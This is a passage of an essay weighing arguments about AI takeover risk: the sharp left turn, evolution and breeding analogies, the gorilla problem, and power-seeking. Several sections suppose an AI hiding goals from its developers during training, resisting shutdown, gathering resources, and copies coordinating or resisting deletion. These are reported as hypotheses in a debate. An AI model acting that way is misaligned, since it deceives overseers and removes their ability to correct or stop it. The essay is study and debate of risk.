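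Pope answered that a fast takeoff alone is not a sharp left turn, which also requires alignment to fail. That is correct by Soares's definition, but Pope's evidence that alignment will hold comes from systems too weak to do much harm if their alignment failed. Mowshowitz accepts that this is some evidence, since current techniques might have failed even on current systems. It is weak evidence that they will work on an AI that can outwit its developers.

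Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about what counts as evidence. Pope imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. He says other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars from this. Mowshowitz replies that if a leading carmaker did this, people would learn something about how far to trust carmakers. He adds that few historical comparisons would meet Pope's standard, because the causes never match exactly.

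Probability makes the dispute clearer. Let *G* be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to make sharp left turns, and *H* the fact that humans made one. Then

odds of *G* after seeing *H* = odds of *G* before × P(*H* if *G* is true) / P(*H* if *G* is false)

Pope thinks evolution wasted so much learning that humans would have made the leap either way. If he is right, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds stay the same. Mowshowitz argues that we would surely be less worried about AI if civilisation had instead grown steadily over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, so what did happen should make us somewhat more worried. Pope considers that imagined history almost impossible.

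Suppose the leap had a 50 per cent chance of happening without a general tendency and was certain to happen with one. Someone who initially thought the tendency had a 10 per cent chance of existing should then raise that to about 18 per cent. Mowshowitz can therefore be right that evolution is evidence, even if it is not strong evidence. It would be strong only if reasons peculiar to evolution were very unlikely to have produced the human leap.

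Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone understands the human case well enough to say. Animals pass on what they gain during their lives in many ways. Parents teach, offspring imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it, which may help monkeys copy one another. If passing on knowledge brought such a large advantage, and monkeys already had some of what it requires, Kulveit finds it odd that they did not gain that advantage much earlier.

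He suggests that culture may have become a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread, changed and competed much as genes do. That process could have led to fire, symbolic language and trade. Nobody knows what the equivalent for AI would be, but if there is one, it makes a sudden jump more likely.

A reader replied that imitation copies an action without the reason for it, and that beavers don't build better dams with each generation. The reply supports Pope on one point, because other animals transmit some knowledge but accumulate very little. It doesn't explain why humans began to accumulate knowledge. Pope's account is plausible, but concluding that evolution provides no evidence at all requires more certainty about human prehistory than anyone has.

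AI models also lose what they learn in conversation. Kulveit points out that if someone explains a new idea to GPT-4, the model won't remember it in a new conversation. Developers can save notes or use old conversations to train later models, but a method that let millions of copies reliably pool what they learned might still produce a jump. It would probably be smaller than the one humans made, because AI models start with much of humanity's written knowledge.

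Byrnes raises a different problem for Pope in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). To make progress, people must judge which ideas make sense and build on those, as well as transmit ideas. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. At the time, Byrnes thought that public AI models could do this only to a limited extent, and that training worked best where something external could check the answers, such as the rules of chess or a program that verifies proofs. AI has since reached research-level mathematics, where software can check proofs. Law and military strategy have no comparable check, so success in mathematics does not show how well AI can judge its own ideas in those fields.

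### What human desires reveal about AI goals

Soares's prediction about alignment could be right even without a sudden leap in ability. It depends on whether training tends to produce goals other than the intended one, and human desires seem to be an example. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks readers whether they would agree to die if something used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would. Byrnes adds that people who really wanted to spread their genes would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

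Others think evolution has done rather well. As Byrnes summarises them, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that humans have not gone extinct, that most still want children and that their descendants may settle other planets. Yet in most countries women now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number needed to keep the population stable. Kaj Sotala questions the standard in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Natural selection gave people hunger, lust and a taste for sugar, and they still have all three. On this view, people have not abandoned the goal of spreading their genes, because evolution never put that goal in their minds.

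Pope's more damaging objection is that AI training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, not to evolution. A modern person is a new brain that learned from different experiences, not an ancient person moved to new surroundings. Human history therefore doesn't show how a trained system behaves when its circumstances change. According to a summary of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope also notes that evolution could not penalise a liking for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can correct an AI when it does something they dislike. But this helps only with behaviour developers can bring about and recognise during training.

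Byrnes accepts that learning within a lifetime is the better comparison, but thinks it still gives cause for concern. He imagines a designer called Ev who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave as many descendants as possible. Ev gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate rewards that make sugar pleasant and injury painful. She tests them in Africa and they behave as she hoped. When she returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream, taking drugs to suppress their hunger and exploring imaginary worlds in video games. The innate rewards are the same, but people have used their knowledge to create options that Ev never tested.

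AI developers can supervise their systems much more closely than Ev did. They can also teach an AI to respect preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. For example, nearly everyone knows that they don't want an engineered plague, though few people could create one. The researcher Beren Millidge therefore argues that alignment should generalise further than capabilities. Byrnes accepts this point but remains mostly pessimistic, because an AI can know about a preference without having a lasting motive to respect it.

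A third comparison is with animal breeding. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes this comparison as a correction to the 2025 book. Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a network's connections. Christiano has suggested that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably have those traits across the whole range of present human ability. He thinks that if careful people kept control of the breeding, it might work far beyond that range before it failed.

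| | Evolution | Learning in one lifetime | Breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Natural selection | Changes in a brain's synapses | Choosing which animals mate |
| What it rewards | Leaving descendants | Innate pleasures and relief from pain | Traits the breeder wants |
| The trained AI | Humans as a species | One adult | A domesticated animal |
| The developer | Nobody | Ev, in Byrnes's story | The breeder |
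| Result | People who use contraception | People who enjoy ice cream and video games | Mostly obedient dogs |

Breeding resembles AI development in that someone with foresight chooses what to keep. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, the opposite of what competition in the wild usually favours. They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since some breeders wanted aggressive dogs and an army might want lethal AI.

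The comparison is weakest where an animal's behaviour reveals more about it than an AI's would. Darwin observed that a breeder can select only for "external and visible characters". A dog can't work out what the breeder is looking for and pretend to have it, but a sufficiently capable AI might. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is circular, because an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. However, the AI would not need to be selfish at the start, since any goal that its developers would want to correct could give it a reason to hide that goal.

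Experiments on AI provide more direct evidence than any of these analogies. The maze-playing agent that kept collecting keys it didn't need shows on a small scale that skills can carry over to new conditions when the intended goal does not. But the agent did not hide its preference, and its abilities did not suddenly increase.

### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named the comparison with gorillas "the gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas have since lost control of their future, though they have not become weaker. Boudry and Friederich report that people and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals.

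Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes the argument without the gorilla comparison. He argues that our intelligence gives us power over other species, and that we are going to build machines more intelligent than ourselves. We will therefore have to keep power forever over something more powerful than we are. By power, he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

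The fate of gorillas is good evidence that one species' survival can come to depend on the choices of a more capable one, but it isn't evidence of what an AI would choose. Some people have endangered gorillas by hunting them and clearing their forests, while others have protected them in reserves. Both groups are human, but they want different things. Gorillas also had no influence over how human minds developed, whereas people decide how to train AI. Predicting disaster from the gorilla problem therefore requires a separate argument that AI will have goals that conflict with ours.

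Even the part of the analogy about ability relies on a single case, that of humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, points out that leopards live alongside chimpanzees and sometimes prey on them, although chimpanzees are presumably cleverer. The essay finds no general pattern of cleverer animals dominating less clever ones. Humans may instead have crossed a threshold that no other species has reached. If so, an AI slightly more intelligent than people would not automatically dominate them, and nobody knows whether there is another threshold above human intelligence.

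Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, raises the related objection that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but this has not protected them. An AI could likewise be worse than people at some tasks and still overpower them if it was better at the ones that bring power.

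### Whether AI would seek power

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status, but it doesn't create a desire for status any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans are also intelligent, but the females do not compete for dominance. AI has not had to survive natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for it to have a survival instinct.

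The examples show that high intelligence can exist without a strong drive to dominate. But the gorilla problem doesn't require such a drive. People who clear a forest usually want timber or farmland and have no interest in dominating the gorillas. An AI could harm people in the same way while pursuing some other goal.

Russell replies that a machine with almost any objective will try to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the objective once it has been turned off. Money, computing power and influence are also useful for many purposes, so an AI might seek them without anyone having given it a desire for power, and without feeling anything like ambition.

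This applies most clearly to an agent that plans far ahead and has a goal it can always pursue further. A chess program plays to win but does nothing to stop its user from closing it, because it considers only moves on the board. For an AI with a small, short-lived task, seizing power might also be more trouble than it is worth, even if power would help with the task.

The Hawk-Dove game makes this more precise. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain why animals often avoid serious fights. Two animals compete for something worth *V*. "Hawks" fight for it and "doves" give way. When two hawks meet, one wins *V* and the other loses *C* through injury. If *C* is greater than *V*, the share of hawks in the population settles at *V*/*C*. For example, if *V* is 2 and *C* is 10, one animal in five is a hawk.

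A commenter on the chimpanzee essay uses the game to argue that greater intelligence doesn't always win and that peaceful strategies can survive. But peaceful strategies survive in the model only if fights are harmful enough. If *C* falls below *V*, every animal does better as a hawk. An AI about as powerful as humanity would have a reason to compromise, because conflict would be risky for it. An AI that could disable its opponents at little risk would not have that reason, so its restraint would have to come from its goals.

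### Cooperation among people and among copies

An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla, but humans prevailed over other animals because they worked together and built on what others had learned, which Boudry and Friederich call collective intelligence. Humans cooperate in far larger numbers than chimpanzees and bonobos. According to Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, these apes rarely live in groups of more than a hundred, partly because clever primates are good at cheating and large groups give them more opportunities.

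If cooperation is the source of human power, a single AI cleverer than any person would not have the advantage over humanity that humans have over gorillas. It would face governments, armies and companies with their own AI systems. This is a strong objection to the idea that one machine could outthink everyone, but it assumes that the machine would act alone.

Software is easy to copy. A commenter on the chimpanzee essay notes that it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, whereas an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. Another suggests that the copies could share the same goals and update one another's memories. Humans needed language, laws and long-standing institutions to cooperate on a large scale, but copies of an AI might need much less.

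The copies would not automatically cooperate. If each aimed for the highest score on its own task, two copies could be rivals, just as two equally ambitious people can be. They would have more reason to work together if they shared a goal for the world. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest. People might also be able to monitor the messages between them.

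One commenter doubts that AI could ever surpass us as we surpassed chimpanzees, because humans already accumulate knowledge and AI could only do it faster. But a large enough difference in speed could have much the same effect. Another commenter imagines being awake for only one day each month while everyone else lives as usual. After a few such days, the developments would be overwhelming.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between companies already subjects AI to natural selection, which will favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich disagree, because developers and customers decide which systems survive and can choose obedient ones. They would expect trouble if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Systems that resisted deletion would then leave more copies, and the survival instinct that Zador and LeCun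 consider unnecessary for AI could evolve. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral, and conclude that people must keep control over which AI systems reproduce.
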